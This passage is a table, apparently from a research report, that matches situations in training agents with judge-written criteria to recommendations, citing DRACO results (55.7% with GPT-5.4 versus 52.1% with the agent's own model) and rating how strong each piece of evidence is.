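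| Tasks vary widely | Write new criteria for each task | In DRACO, step credit helped with new criteria but not with a fixed rubric | Weak: no experiment varied how different the tasks were |
| A strong judge is affordable | Use it to write and apply the criteria | DRACO averaged 55.7% with GPT-5.4 and 52.1% with the agent's own model | Moderate: one training run with each judge |
| A strong judge is too expensive | Use it to write criteria and check samples, and let a cheaper model do the scoring | The agent's own model applied criteria well but wrote them poorly | Weak: nobody has trained an agent this way in these studies |
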